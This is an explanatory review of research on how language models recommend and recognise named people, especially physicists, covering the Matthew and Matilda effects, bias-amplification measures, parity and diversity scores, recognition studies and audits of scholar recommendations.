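# How language models recommend people, and whether they amplify existing reputations

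## Reputation, prominence and how skew is measured

People ask AI assistants such as ChatGPT which surgeon to see or whom to invite to a conference. Asked to name five leading physicists, an assistant usually adds a line of praise for each. These answers consist of reputational claims, which are statements about how good, expert, trustworthy or talented someone is, or how good other people think they are. Researchers have begun to study such claims through audits, in which they send a model many controlled questions and measure patterns in the answers. In much of this work, researchers test whether the models favour people who are already famous, and men over women.

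The word "leading" can mean several things at once. A physicist can be good at physics, be considered good by colleagues, and have prominence, meaning that the name is highly visible, for instance in citations, prize lists or press coverage. These usually go together, or the request would make little sense, but a physicist can have one without the others, and colleagues sometimes take decades to recognize good work. *The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968), by the sociologist Robert Merton, recalls that the Royal Society turned down Waterston's paper on molecular velocity, now a classic, as "nothing but nonsense". It also recalls that Mendel was disappointed by the silence that met his work on heredity and refused to publish more of it.

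An assistant works from text, which records mentions directly and esteem fairly well, but records quality only as far as somebody has written about it. There is also no correct list to check its recommendations against. Computer Weekly's *Can LLMs understand scientists?* reports that a group of auditors in Vienna could not test for a scientist's absolute influence because no "ground truth" for it exists.

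### How an assistant comes up with names

Skew can enter at any stage of training a language model or generating its answers. According to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed*, the company gathers public web pages, forums and blogs, adds material from partners, users and paid trainers, and trains a model to predict the next word in such text. Training adjusts a large set of numbers inside the model rather than building a table of physicists that it could look up and sort. If certain names tend to follow phrases like "leading physicist" in the training text, the model becomes likely to produce those names when a user asks. A later stage of tuning, called post-training, then shapes how the model answers. The model chooses words with some randomness, so the same question can produce different names on different days. OpenAI adds that answers may include personal information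 about people who appear many times on the public internet, such as public figures. Some assistants also use retrieval, which means they fetch web pages when a user asks a question and draw on them for the answer.

### The Matthew and Matilda effects

The worry that fame brings more fame is much older than language models. Merton drew on Harriet Zuckerman's interviews with American Nobel laureates, who repeatedly told her that well-known scientists got too much credit and unknown ones too little for comparable work. This happened both when a famous scientist and a junior one wrote a paper together and when two people of unequal rank made the same discovery independently. One laureate said he put his own name last because "people will credit me anyway for the whole thing". Merton called this the Matthew effect, after the verse in the Gospel of Matthew in which people who have plenty are given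 more and people who have little lose even that.

Merton also cited a survey in which the sociologists Stephen and Jonathan Cole asked more than 1,300 American physicists which of 120 named colleagues' work they knew. Nobel laureates had a visibility score of 85 per cent, other members of the National Academy of Sciences 72, winners of lesser awards 38 and physicists without awards 17. Visibility rose steeply with honours, but this doesn't establish that the honours were undeserved, and Merton treated the figures as tangential evidence.

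He also saw a use for the effect. Scientists cannot read everything, so they use the author's name as a cue to what is worth reading, and a result with a famous name on it spreads faster. The cue is informative because people who did important work before are more likely to do it again, but it can also mislead. A committee of the British Association once rejected a paper by Lord Rayleigh when his name had somehow come off the manuscript, then found merits in it after learning that he had written it. An assistant that relies on prominence is using much the same cue, which can help or mislead it in the same way.

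Fixing the length of a list, as in "five leading physicists", excludes some people whose standing is about equal to that of those included. Merton called this the problem of "the 41st chair", after the French Academy, which has only forty seats and never admitted Descartes, Molière or Proust. He thought judges' mistakes explained some exclusions, but that most came from the fixed number of places. In a field with fifty people of about equal standing, a person or model choosing five must settle near-ties somehow, and prominence is an easy way to do it.

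In *The Matthew Matilda Effect in Science*, Margaret Rossiter (1993), a historian of American women in science, took up the second half of the verse. She observed that people mostly used Merton's phrase for the over-recognition of those at the top and had no phrase for the under-recognition of those at the bottom. She named the under-recognition of women's scientific work the Matilda effect, after Matilda Joslyn Gage, a nineteenth-century suffragist who had described the pattern and whom later generations largely forgot. Rossiter's best-known case is Lise Meitner, who worked with Otto Hahn for decades and in 1939 recognised that their results meant nuclear fission. Hahn alone received the Nobel Prize. Chien-Shiung Wu ran the experiment that proved parity is not conserved, but the Nobel Prize went to two male theorists. Zuckerman is another example, since Merton conceded twenty years later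 that she should have been a co-author of his paper.

Cases like these are chosen because they are striking, so Rossiter also counted the women in reference works. The 1966 directory *Modern Men of Science* profiled 426 living scientists, nine of them women. The *Dictionary of Scientific Biography* had about 2,000 entries, 25 of them on women. In an experiment published in 2013 and described by Smithsonian Magazine, both men and women judged research papers by men to be stronger than papers by women.

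Search engines and citation rankings raised the same concern before chatbots did. Lisette Espín-Noboa, one of the Vienna auditors, told Computer Weekly that in 2021 she looked for keynote speakers on Google Scholar, which ranks researchers by citations, and found page after page of men. Citation counts rise with age and with the size of a field, and her colleague Daniele Barolo pointed out that the ranking reinforces itself, because readers find the most cited authors first, read them, and cite them again. Espín-Noboa had also studied PageRank, which ranks items by the links they receive and was the basis of Google's early search engine, and found that it can put minority groups at a disadvantage. A chatbot shows the user less than Google Scholar does. Google Scholar's ranking rule is public and users can click through to more results, but a chatbot's list of five names comes without a stated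 rule or any further names.

### Reflecting a skew and enlarging it

If an assistant asked for physicists names nine men and one woman, it may be passing on a skew that already exists in physics or in writing about physics, and it may also be adding to that skew. Amplification means that the skew in a model's answers is larger than the skew in the population or source they are compared with. *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* (2022) gives the usual technical definition, in which a model makes certain predictions for some groups more often than the statistics of its training data would suggest.

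A model trained to match its data can still exaggerate a skew in that data if it always gives the likeliest answer. *Data Feedback Loops* (2022) illustrates this with a set of pictures that has two nurses for every doctor, and a model that has to label the unclear ones. A model that says "nurse" at random two times in three preserves the proportion, but one that always gives the likelier label says "nurse" every time. The same arithmetic applies to names. Suppose one physicist accounts for 30 per cent of the sentences about leading physicists and nobody else accounts for more than 10 per cent. A model that samples in proportion would put that physicist first in 30 answers out of 100, while one that always picks the likeliest name would do so in all 100.

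Language models do something similar when they invent people. *Generating the Modal Worker* (van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) had four models write more than 1.5 million profiles of fictional workers in 41 American occupations, then compared the profiles with government labour statistics. The models mostly picked one gender for each occupation and repeated it. The study fitted a line to the models' shares against the real ones to separate two kinds of distortion. If the whole line is too high or too low, the model over- or under-represents a group in every occupation. If the slope is above 1, the model exaggerates existing differences, making mostly male jobs more male and mostly female jobs more female. All four models exaggerated gender in this way. An earlier study of Google Image Search, on which the paper built, had found both distortions. Women were under-represented across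 occupations, and stereotypes were stronger than in the workforce figures.

Skews can also change, and even reverse, between training and use. Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Can Bias Go?*, traced gender and occupation through OLMo, a model whose training text is public. Only 28 of 220 occupations appeared more often with female words than with male ones in that text, and women were under-represented compared with the actual workforce. Their share was slightly lower still in the untuned model's output, and tuning raised it somewhat. Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, found the opposite problem in the newer OLMo 3. When they asked for stories about workers of unstated gender, each tuning stage raised the odds that the worker would be a woman, and by the last stage those odds were 3.14 times the untuned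 model's. Women ended up over-represented compared with labour statistics, except in the most heavily male jobs. The tuning text does not explain this, because female words outnumbered male ones by only 7.7 per cent and most of the 15 occupations in the study appeared there mainly with men.

The form of the request also matters. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026) reports that women appeared in 1 to 18 per cent of the pictures of scientists that image generators produced, whereas they make up 48 per cent of scientists in American workforce data. *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male* (2026) reports that language models can match a country's gender patterns when asked about them, yet still lean male when they generate media in local languages. All of these studies concern imaginary people. A model that recommends real physicists can only choose from those who exist,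 so the percentages do not apply to it. The studies still rule out any general assumption about which way a model will lean.

Whether a model appears to amplify a skew can depend on which training data its output is compared with. *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (Seshadri, Singh and Elazar, 2023) measured how much further the gender split in pictures from the image generator Stable Diffusion was from even than the split in its training pictures. For engineers, women appeared in 25 per cent of the training pictures and 10 per cent of the generated ones, an apparent amplification of 15 points. But captions tend to mention gender when it is unexpected. Captions stated the gender for 68 per cent of the pictures of female mechanics, but only 30 per cent of those of male mechanics. The prompts used in the study never mentioned gender. Among training pictures of engineers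 whose captions didn't mention it either, the share of women was also 10 per cent, so there was no amplification. Across 62 occupations, average amplification fell from 12.57 points to 4.35 when the researchers compared prompts with captions of the same kind.

Something similar could happen with names. If articles mention women physicists mainly under headings such as "women in physics", a plain request for physicists will resemble the other articles, and the model may repeat the names in those, which include fewer women.

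### Parity, diversity and popularity

The audits of scholar recommendation discussed under "Who is named when a model lists experts" and "What changes when users ask for a different list" use a few simple measures. *Whose Name Comes Up?* (Espín-Noboa and Méndez, 2026) defines the first two.

Parity is the closeness between the make-up of a list and that of a reference population, the group against which one judges it. For each category, such as women or men, take the category's share of the list, p, and its share of the reference population, q. Then

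Parity = 1 − ½ × Σ |p − q|

where the sum runs over all categories. The result is 1 when the shares match exactly and falls towards 0 as they diverge. The half is there because every point one category gains, another must lose, and the sum would otherwise count it twice.

Diversity leaves the population out. It measures how evenly the list itself is spread over the categories, using Shannon entropy, a standard measure of spread, divided by the largest value it could take with n categories:

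Diversity = −Σ p log p ÷ log n

A list in which everyone belongs to one category scores 0, and a perfectly even list scores 1.

In a field where 20 per cent of the researchers are women, a list of ten names with one woman has shares of 0.1 women and 0.9 men, against 0.2 and 0.8 in the field. The differences are 0.1 each and half their sum is 0.1, so parity is 0.9. The list's diversity is about 0.47. A list of five women and five men has a diversity of 1 but a parity of only 0.7. The table adds two more lists and a column that uses only the most cited researchers as the reference population, assuming 10 per cent of them are women.

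| Women in a list of ten | Parity with the whole field (20% women) | Parity with the most cited (10% women) | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.72 |
| 5 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 1.0 |

A list with no women scores better on parity with this field than a list that is half women. The formula measures the size of a gap but not its direction, so a parity score means little unless the reader also knows which group is underrepresented.

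Chance also affects lists this small. If ten names were drawn at random from the whole field, more than a third of the draws would contain one woman or none, and average parity would be about 0.9, the same as for the list with one woman. A single list of that kind is therefore not evidence of skew, but a thousand of them, from many differently worded requests, would be.

Popularity bias is a recommender's tendency to pick prominent people more often than their share of the suitable candidates. A later audit, also called *Whose Name Comes Up?* (Sánchez-Guzmán, Eberhard and colleagues, 2026), measures it as the share of recommended names that fall in the top third of scholars in its database, ranked by number of citations and, separately, by number of publications. A random draw would score about one third.

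This measure is coarse. The database holds about two million biologists, so the top third by citations contains more than 600,000 people, and a list of Nobel laureates gets the same score as a list of respectable professors little known outside their specialty. Espín-Noboa and Méndez use a finer division, with the top 5 per cent as a separate elite. Neither division establishes how prominent the people on a list should be. A user who asks for leading physicists wants names from near the top, so a score close to 1 may just mean that the model followed the request.

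### Which population to compare with

The list with one woman under-represents women compared with the whole field, but exactly matches the share of women in the most cited group. Whether it counts as skewed therefore depends on the reference population, and the right reference population depends on what the user wants. Someone who asks for leading physicists doesn't expect a random sample of everyone with a physics paper, so the whole field is too broad a standard for that request. The most cited few hundred would be far too narrow for a request like "a physicist who could talk to my daughter's class".

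In practice, auditors often use the database they already have for comparison. Espín-Noboa and Méndez use one from the American Physical Society, whose journals cover much of the profession since 1893. This coverage makes it good for checking whether a recommended person exists, but it is less suitable as a standard for gender parity because it pools living physicists with long-dead ones. If women were rarer in earlier decades, a list of today's physicists could match the share of women in the database and still fall below their share of the profession today.

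Comparing the people a model recommends with the most cited people may not hold merit constant. As Rossiter notes, highly cited authors may be better in some sense, or they may be better placed. She describes an argument that relied on citations in the same way. Jonathan Cole's *Fair Science* (1979) compared women and men who took their doctorates in 1957, found that the women published less and were cited less often, and concluded that their lower academic ranks were deserved. Most critics did not accept that conclusion. If the treatment of women also affects who gets published and cited, adjusting for citations removes part of the effect being studied.

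Citation counts partly reflect a paper's influence, but they also shape opinions of the paper, which people then take the counts to confirm. In *Status drives how we cite*, Teplitskiy, Duede and colleagues (2020) asked 9,380 researchers about 17,154 references in their own papers. In 54 per cent of cases, the cited work had had little or no influence on the research. The chance that a reference had a major influence rose from 6.2 per cent for a paper with one citation to 20.6 per cent for a paper with 10,000, which suggests that citation counts understate the influence of famous papers. The survey also included an experiment in which some respondents, chosen at random, saw a paper's citation count before rating it. For papers in the less cited half of their field, seeing the count lowered ratings of quality, significance and novelty.

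Comparing a model's recommendations with a top-cited reference group can therefore show whether the model adds skew beyond that in the citation record, but not whether the record was fair. Labour statistics have a related limit. Van der Linden and colleagues warn that the workforce figures in their study describe how things are and should not be taken as an ideal. A model that copied the proportions of *Modern Men of Science* would have nearly perfect parity with that directory, even though only about two in every hundred names would be women's.

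### Guessing gender and ethnicity from names

Most of these measures depend on identifying the women on a list, but publication databases seldom record gender. Auditors therefore use software that infers gender from names, and they infer ethnicity in a similar way. Espín-Noboa and Méndez report F1 scores of 0.95 for gender and 0.84 for ethnicity, where 1 means that the software finds every member of a category and mislabels nobody.

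Both audits state that they measure perception rather than identity. The software's guess is close to the right measure of whether users see women among the experts, because a reader looking at unfamiliar names also has only the names to go on. It is only a proxy for whether women get the credit they have earned.

If the software mislabels men and women at the same rate, its errors make a skew look smaller than it is. Suppose it mislabels one woman in twenty as a man and one man in twenty as a woman. A field with 20 per cent women then appears to have 23 per cent, since there are more men to mislabel, and a large set of lists with 10 per cent women appears to have 14. The measured gap is nine points, while the real gap is ten. If the software makes more errors on names from some languages than from others, the skew could look either larger or smaller than it is.

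The categories are also crude. Espín-Noboa and Méndez sort physicists from around the world into four groups that come from American usage (Asian, Black, Hispanic and White), and software that assigns gender from a first name cannot recognise a non-binary person. The diversity calculation leaves out names the software cannot classify, so the score for a list of ten people may describe only six of them.

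## How a person becomes known to a model

Recognition is a model's ability to describe a named person correctly from training alone. A model can recognize a physicist only if its training text contained something about that physicist. Recognizing someone is easier than recommending them, because the user supplies the name. But recognition limits recommendations, since a model can recommend someone absent from its training text only if it finds them through retrieval.

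### How often the text links a name to a fact

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) measured how a model's accuracy on a question depends on the number of relevant documents in its training data. They took trivia questions, such as where Dante was born, and counted the training documents that mentioned both the subject and the answer, in this case Dante and Florence. BLOOM, a large open model, answered about 25 per cent of questions correctly when ten documents mentioned both, and over 55 per cent when 10,000 did. For pairs that rarely appeared together, the number of documents that mentioned only one of the two did not predict accuracy. By the same logic, a model would learn little about a physicist's discoveries from a thousand conference programmes that only print her name.

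People who had the relevant text in front of them did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, the opposite of the models' pattern, which suggests that questions about rare facts aren't simply harder. Kandpal and colleagues also trained a smaller model twice, the second time without any of the relevant documents for a sample of questions. Accuracy dropped sharply on questions that many documents had supported, which suggests that the model had learned the answers from those documents. The researchers also found that largely the same facts were common in five separately gathered collections of training text. Companies that collect their own text may therefore still end up with models that can answer questions about the same people.

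Models did poorly on questions about academics in early tests. *Head-to-Tail* (2023) reports that GPT-4 correctly answered only 16 per cent of questions about even the most popular entries in the paper's academic category.

Newer models store far more facts, but they can't always recall them. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They checked whether a model had stored a fact by having it complete the passage leading up to that fact, and they checked recall by asking ordinary questions. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95 to 98 per cent of the facts, but failed to recall between a quarter and a third when they answered without reasoning first.

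The popularity of a Wikipedia page mattered much more for recall than for storage. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5 per cent of facts from the most viewed fifth of pages and 94.5 per cent from the least viewed fifth. Of the facts it had stored, it recalled 84.6 per cent from the most viewed pages and 63.3 per cent from the least viewed. Reasoning before answering narrowed the recall gap from 21 points to 12.5. So a model may well have stored the facts about a scientist with a little-read Wikipedia page and still fail to recall them. But the test covers only facts on Wikipedia, and most researchers have no page there.

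Recall also depends on the direction of the question. GPT-5 recalled 82.9 per cent of stored facts when the question followed the order of the source text, and 74 per cent when it reversed that order. Reversed questions were no harder in multiple-choice form. A biography usually gives the name before the achievements, whereas someone looking for an expert describes the achievements and asks for a name. A model could therefore describe someone well when asked about them, but fail to name them when asked for an expert.

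### Varied wording and shared names

Repetition works better when the wording varies. *Physics of Language Models* (2023) used invented biographies to control exactly what text about each person a model was trained on. A model trained on five wordings of each biography, with the sentences shuffled, and then on questions about some of the people, correctly answered 96.6 per cent of questions about the others. With a single wording, the figure was 9.7 per cent. A model may similarly fail to answer questions about a researcher whose university biography appears word for word on twenty websites.

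Text about famous people can also help a model learn about obscure ones. In another experiment from *Physics of Language Models*, the training text included only one version of each biography for one group of people. Adding a second group, the "celebrities", with several versions of each biography, raised accuracy on the first group from 4.4 to 86.8 per cent. The benefit depended on the two groups' biographies having a similar form, which is easier to ensure for invented people, like those in the experiment, than for real people on the web.

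How a text refers to someone may also matter. *LMEnt* (2025) reports that how often a fact appears does not fully explain whether a model learns it, and that learning also varies with whether the text uses full names or expressions like "he" and "the 47th president".

Models can also mix up people who share a name. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024) collected 500 ambiguous names from Wikipedia, each shared by an average of 4.6 entries, and showed that models can write biographies in which every fact is true of someone, but not all are true of the same person. A model might, for example, credit someone with a real prize that a namesake won.

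### What citations do and don't explain

Researchers outside an AI company usually can't count how often its training text mentions a scientist, so they often use citations as a stand-in. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), by Bojie Li, compared the citation records of 345 computer scientists with how often 140 models answered questions about them correctly. Average recognition rose from 7 per cent for people with fewer than 100 citations to 59 per cent for those with 10,000 or more. Citations and the h-index together explained about 35 per cent of the variation in recognition between researchers. (An h-index of 20 means that someone has 20 papers with at least 20 citations each.) Few people with low citation counts were well recognised, but many with high counts were not recognised either.

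At similar citation counts, models recognised 22.6 per cent of researchers with common East Asian surnames and 44.6 per cent of those with unusual names, although these groups may differ in other ways. Models recognised at least 86 per cent of the researchers who were associated with a very popular tool or had their own Wikipedia page, against 34 per cent of the others. Recognition also varied by field, averaging 44 per cent in programming languages and 18 per cent in computer architecture. Li suggests this is due to the number of tutorials, blog posts and course materials in each field, but did not measure that material directly.

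Some of the unexplained variation comes from errors in the citation data. Li looked into researchers who seemed highly cited but almost unknown to the models, and the data had credited several of them with papers by people with the same name in other sciences.

*The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (Li and Shi, 2026) introduces a measure called NameRank. Li and Shi asked 36 models about a person or thing, giving the name and a short description, such as a job and field. Another model then judged whether each answer contained at least one specific, correct fact that was not in the description or given away by it. The NameRank score is the share of the 36 models that passed. Invented people scored 0.02 or less, so even a low score above that level is evidence that some models have learned about the person or thing.

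Winners of the Nobel Prize in Physics since 2000 averaged 0.98 and computer science professors 0.55. Ordinary working researchers averaged 0.40, gold medallists at the International Mathematical Olympiad 0.12, and people in the long author list of OpenAI's GPT-5 system card 0.09. Citations explained about 22 per cent of the variation among working researchers, less than in Li's earlier study. The sample of working researchers included only people with 500 to 30,000 citations, and leaving out the extremes tends to lower the share of variation that citations explain.

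In seven of ten pairs, a tool or company scored higher than the person behind it. FlashAttention, a method for running language models faster, scored 0.94, while its creator Tri Dao scored 0.72. Li and Shi attribute this to people often writing about a tool without naming its maker. Consistent with this, they found that across 258 news events, the peak of public attention predicted recognition much better than how long the attention lasted, probably because most of the articles appear at the peak.

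The scores depend partly on the judge. When Li and Shi tried GPT-5.1 as the judge on a sample of answers, it accepted 42 per cent, compared with 57 per cent for the original judge, Gemini 3 Flash. The ranking of the groups stayed the same, so the comparisons are more reliable than the absolute numbers. Asking a model whom it knows can't replace scoring its answers. When models had to pick which of two names they knew better, their choices followed how widely the whole panel knew each name and had little to do with each model's own record.

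### A test on 100,000 physicists

*Unequal Scientific Recognition in the Age of LLMs* (Liu, Elekes and colleagues, 2025) is the largest of these recognition studies. The researchers asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to profile each of 100,000 physicists from OpenAlex, an open database of research. Each profile had to cover research areas, affiliations, collaborators and main contributions. The models were told to reply "Not recognized" if they did not recognise a name.

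An answer counted only if gender and region matched the records exactly and names, collaborators and publications matched closely. Between 3 per cent (GPT-4o) and 14 per cent (Claude) of the output passed. The models' answers agreed most about physicists with more than 10,000 citations, so asking a second model is least likely to produce new names among people who are already famous.

The study then estimated how likely women and men were to be recognized, first without adjustment and then among people with similar citations, publications and career stage. It did the same for how likely they were to have a Wikipedia page.

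| | Women, unadjusted | Men, unadjusted | Women, adjusted | Men, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.80% | 2.79% | 1.52% | 2.34% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.45% | 1.27% | 0.59% | 1.16% |
| GPT-4o | 0.24% | 0.83% | 0.45% | 0.69% |
| Wikipedia page | 0.64% | 1.26% | 1.12% | 1.07% |

After adjustment, Wikipedia shows no significant gender gap, but all three models are still more likely to recognise men (p < 0.0001 for each). With 100,000 people, even a tiny difference can be statistically significant, so the size of the gaps matters more. The adjusted gaps are between 0.24 and 0.82 percentage points, which is large in relative terms because the models recognise so few people in the sample. Claude and GPT-4o were about one and a half times as likely to recognise a man as a comparable woman, and Gemini was twice as likely.

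Liu and colleagues say that the gap shrinks among physicists with at least 10,000 citations, but only the ratio between men's and women's recognition rates shrinks, not the difference in percentage points. Claude recognised 71 per cent of the men in this group and 57 per cent of the women, and GPT-4o recognised 52 and 41 per cent. DeepSeek-V3, an open model that the researchers added for comparison, recognised 81 and 70 per cent. Users who ask for leading physicists are most likely to want people from this group.

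The evidence for a gender gap is weaker outside physics. Among highly cited researchers in education, social science and health science, GPT-4o recognised a larger share of men than women in each field, but the uncertainty ranges overlap in all three. In health science, it recognised 46 per cent of men and 43 per cent of women. Li and Shi found that computer science professors with typically male names scored 0.085 higher than those with typically female names, a significant difference. Typically male names also scored higher in their two smaller groups of researchers, but those differences could easily have been due to chance.

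The physics result also calls for caution because the adjustment does not cover subfield or how common a name is, both of which made a large difference in Li's work. The check also required gender to match, so a mistake in the recorded gender would turn a correct answer into a miss. If such mistakes are more common for women, they would produce some of the gap.

Liu and colleagues also reversed the task, giving a model facts about a scientist and asking for the name. Men had no clear lead here. When the model was given only field and affiliations, the chance of a correct name was 26 per cent for women and 27 per cent for men. Adding collaborators raised these figures to 41 and 33 per cent, and adding publications instead raised them to 47 and 42 per cent. The ranges for women are wide, so the results don't show an advantage for women either. A request for an expert also goes from description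 to name, but it gives far less detail and has many acceptable answers.

Region made a bigger difference than gender. After adjustment, Claude recognised 3.3 per cent of physicists in North America and 0.8 per cent of those in Asia. Wikipedia also had a large regional gap, with pages for 1.6 and 0.6 per cent respectively. Claude and GPT-4o widened the gap relative to Wikipedia, but Gemini did not.

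The table supports the authors' conclusion that the models amplify gender disparities relative to Wikipedia. It is less clear whether they amplify the disparities in their training text as a whole, because Wikipedia is a small part of it. News stories, university websites and prize announcements may favour men even where Wikipedia does not, and a model that reproduced all of this faithfully would still show a gap.

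The effect of citations varies by field and region. *Remembering Unequally* (2025) asked three other models to name scientists' coauthors and found that they did better overall for highly cited scientists. The difference was not significant in clinical medicine, and the results were close to equal in North Africa and sub-Saharan Africa.

### Does a Wikipedia page make someone known?

Physicists with a Wikipedia page were 7 to 11 percentage points more likely to be recognised than others with a similar record. But people with pages tend to be better known in general, so this doesn't show that the page is responsible.

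Liu and colleagues therefore looked for a natural experiment. They found 53 physicists whose pages appeared between October 2023, when Claude 3's training text ends, and April 2024, when Claude 3.5's ends. They compared these physicists with similar ones who had no page. To make the comparison group resemble the 53, they estimated each person's probability p of getting a page and gave those without one a weight of p ÷ (1 − p), so that someone with a 20 per cent chance counts a quarter as much as someone with an even chance. Recognition was 27 percentage points higher for those with a new page, with a 95 per cent interval from 17 to 37.

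People don't get Wikipedia pages at random, which weakens the paper's claim that this evidence is causal. Someone may get a page because she has just won a prize, and newspapers will write about the prize at the same time. Both the page and the articles then enter the training text of the next model. Matching on citations and career stage can't remove this problem, since a prize won in January barely changes a citation count by April. *The production of information in the attention economy* (Ciampaglia, Flammini and Menczer, 2015) found that new Wikipedia content tends to come with shifts in public attention, as one would expect if attention often comes first.

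Another weakness of the published formula is that it compares recognition between the two groups without subtracting the earlier model's recognition rate for each group. If Claude 3 recognised more of the 53 than of their peers before the pages existed, that earlier difference would be part of the 27 points.

Li and Shi's results show why the earlier level matters. Models with later cutoffs recognised more people in nearly every group, including people who had been famous for decades. Li and Shi also tested the researchers named on the DeepSeek-V3 technical report, whose names became public as a group in December 2024. Models with later cutoffs recognised these researchers 11 points more often than models with earlier cutoffs did, but the increase for the comparison groups was 35 points. Appearing in the training text was clearly not enough for a model to recognise someone reliably. This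 doesn't contradict the Wikipedia result, because a name in a long author list provides much less information than a biography.

A page probably helps, because it puts a full name next to specific facts and other websites copy and reword it. In the retraining experiment by Kandpal and colleagues, removing such documents also removed knowledge. But 27 points is likely too high an estimate of the page's own effect. A better test would be to write pages for a random half of a list of scientists who qualify for one, then check later models for a difference between the halves.

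### Who gets a Wikipedia page

If Wikipedia pages make people better known to models, it matters who has one. *Female scholars need to achieve more for equal public recognition* (2019) found that, at every level of achievement, women in physics, economics and philosophy were considerably less likely than men to have a page. Donna Strickland had none when she won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 2018, because an editor had decided that her work did not meet Wikipedia's criteria.

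More recent evidence from biology suggests the opposite. Dolan (2026) reports in *Female biology professors are now more likely to have a Wikipedia page* that David Alvarez-Ponce and Niveda Iyengar checked whether 5,825 professors at 146 American research universities had Wikipedia pages. They found that 9.36 per cent of the women had a page, compared with 7.47 per cent of the men. Among full professors, the figures were 19.42 per cent for women and 12.66 per cent for men. Men had better coverage until 2018, and women have had better coverage since 2022.

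Volunteers seem to have caused much of the change. Editors from Women in Red, a project that writes biographies of women, created 78 of the sample's 163 pages about women added since 2015. Men with pages had more publications and citations on average than women with pages, so by that standard the bar is now higher for men. Whether that is unfair to men depends on how well citations measure merit, given that women in academia tend to have heavier teaching loads and fewer research resources.

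The study covers only people in one field who still worked at top American universities in 2024, so it doesn't overturn the 2019 result for physics, economics and philosophy. The adjusted Wikipedia figures from Liu and colleagues suggest that the gap in physics may have closed too, but the two studies used different samples and methods.

Factors other than achievement also affect who has a Wikipedia page. The Signpost (2026), Wikipedia's community newspaper, describes a study of professors on the German Wikipedia in which networking and social media activity both raised the odds of having one. Researchers who promote themselves well may therefore also become better known to models.

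Editing campaigns might also offer a cleaner test of the effect on models. Volunteers filling gaps often write about people who haven't recently been in the news, so a rise in recognition after a campaign would be harder to attribute to other coverage. Models trained on the newer pages may have a smaller gender gap, at least in biology, than the 2024 models that Liu and colleagues tested.

### Model memory as a measure of research impact

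*LLM-Metrics* (Shen, Zhao and Zhu, 2026) proposes using what models remember about papers to measure the papers' importance. It argues that important papers get more exposure, that this exposure ends up in training text, that models remember such papers better, and that questions can measure this memory. The researchers tested 17 models with multiple-choice questions about the titles, authors, methods and venues of 549 computer science papers from 2023 and 2024.

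The scores predicted later citations, but only weakly, with a rank correlation of 0.15 (0 means no relationship and 1 means identical rankings). The correlation was higher, at 0.19, for papers from 2024, which had almost no citations when the models were trained, so the models were not just repeating citation counts. Oddly, the title question, as the paper describes it, includes the title that the model is supposed to pick out.

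Shen and colleagues present the measure as an alternative to citations, which they criticise partly because of the Matthew effect. But they test it by how well it predicts citations, so a high score would partly reflect the same effect. Questions about authors predicted citations best, and a well-known author is likely to attract both more discussion before a model's cutoff and more citations afterwards. The measure may therefore reflect the author's prominence as much as the paper's importance.

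If assistants tend to mention the papers they can recall, using the measure to judge researchers could create a feedback loop like the one in Google Scholar's rankings. Funders who treated a high score as proof of impact would be rewarding exposure that the models had helped create.

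## Who is named when a model lists experts

A model that can describe a physicist when given her name may still never mention her in response to an open request, such as "who are the leading experts on this?" Most research on such requests concerns scholars, because publication databases let auditors check whether a recommended person exists and how often others cite them.

Very broad questions produce the same few names almost every time. Goethals and Rhue (2024), in *One world, one opinion?*, asked GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 in ten languages who the "greatest", "most famous" or "most influential" person was in each of 15 categories, such as poet, economist and military leader. Alan Turing appeared in 96.4 per cent of the 750 answers about computer scientists, and Adam Smith in 96.3 per cent of those about economists. In every category, at least one person appeared in more than two-thirds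 of the answers. Language made some difference in politics, where the models named Gandhi most often in most languages but Mao Zedong most often in Russian and Chinese. Convergence is expected when the question asks for a superstar, so the result can't be generalised to requests for a conference speaker or a supervisor.

The request can also determine most of a list's gender balance. *Evaluating LLMs for Gender Disparities in Notable Persons* (2024) reports that 92 to 93 per cent of the names GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave for Nobel Prize winners were male, as expected, since most laureates are men. Among the names GPT-4 got wrong, about 15 per cent were female, roughly twice the share of women among real laureates.

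### The first large audit

The first large audit of scholar recommendations came from the Vienna group. Barolo, Valentin and colleagues (2025), in *Whose Name Comes Up?*, tested six open models from 2023 and 2024: two sizes each of Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, plus Gemma 2 and Mixtral. The models had five tasks, all in physics:

- list the 5 or 100 most influential experts
- list experts in a subfield
- list physicists active in the 1950s or the 2000s
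- list early-career or senior physicists
- find physicists similar to a given person, whom the auditors call "statistical twins"

Each model answered every request three times a day from 9 December 2024 to 8 January 2025. The auditors compared the names with the American Physical Society's records, which cover 468,090 authors.

Four of the six models named only men when asked for the top five. This is weaker evidence of skew than it sounds. If 15 per cent of the suitable candidates were women, a random draw of five would contain no women 44 per cent of the time, and at least four of six such draws would be all male about a quarter of the time. Repeating the request for a month added less evidence than the number of requests suggests, because the auditors had set the models' randomness to zero and some, especially Mixtral, kept giving much the same list.

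Averaged over all tasks, the proportions of men and women recommended were close to those in the society's records. Men were somewhat over-represented and women slightly so, which is possible because the software classes some names as gender-neutral and the models recommended proportionally fewer people from that group. Four of the models named a higher proportion of women in physics education research, where women are 32 per cent of authors, than in condensed matter physics, where they are 14 per cent.

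The geographic skew was much clearer. Scholars based in the United States made up about 30 per cent of the reference population but more than half of the recommendations in every task. All six models over-represented people whose names the software classed as White and under-represented those it classed as Asian, the largest group in the records. Some of this may reflect where influential physicists work, but that would explain the results for the top five better than those for early-career researchers.

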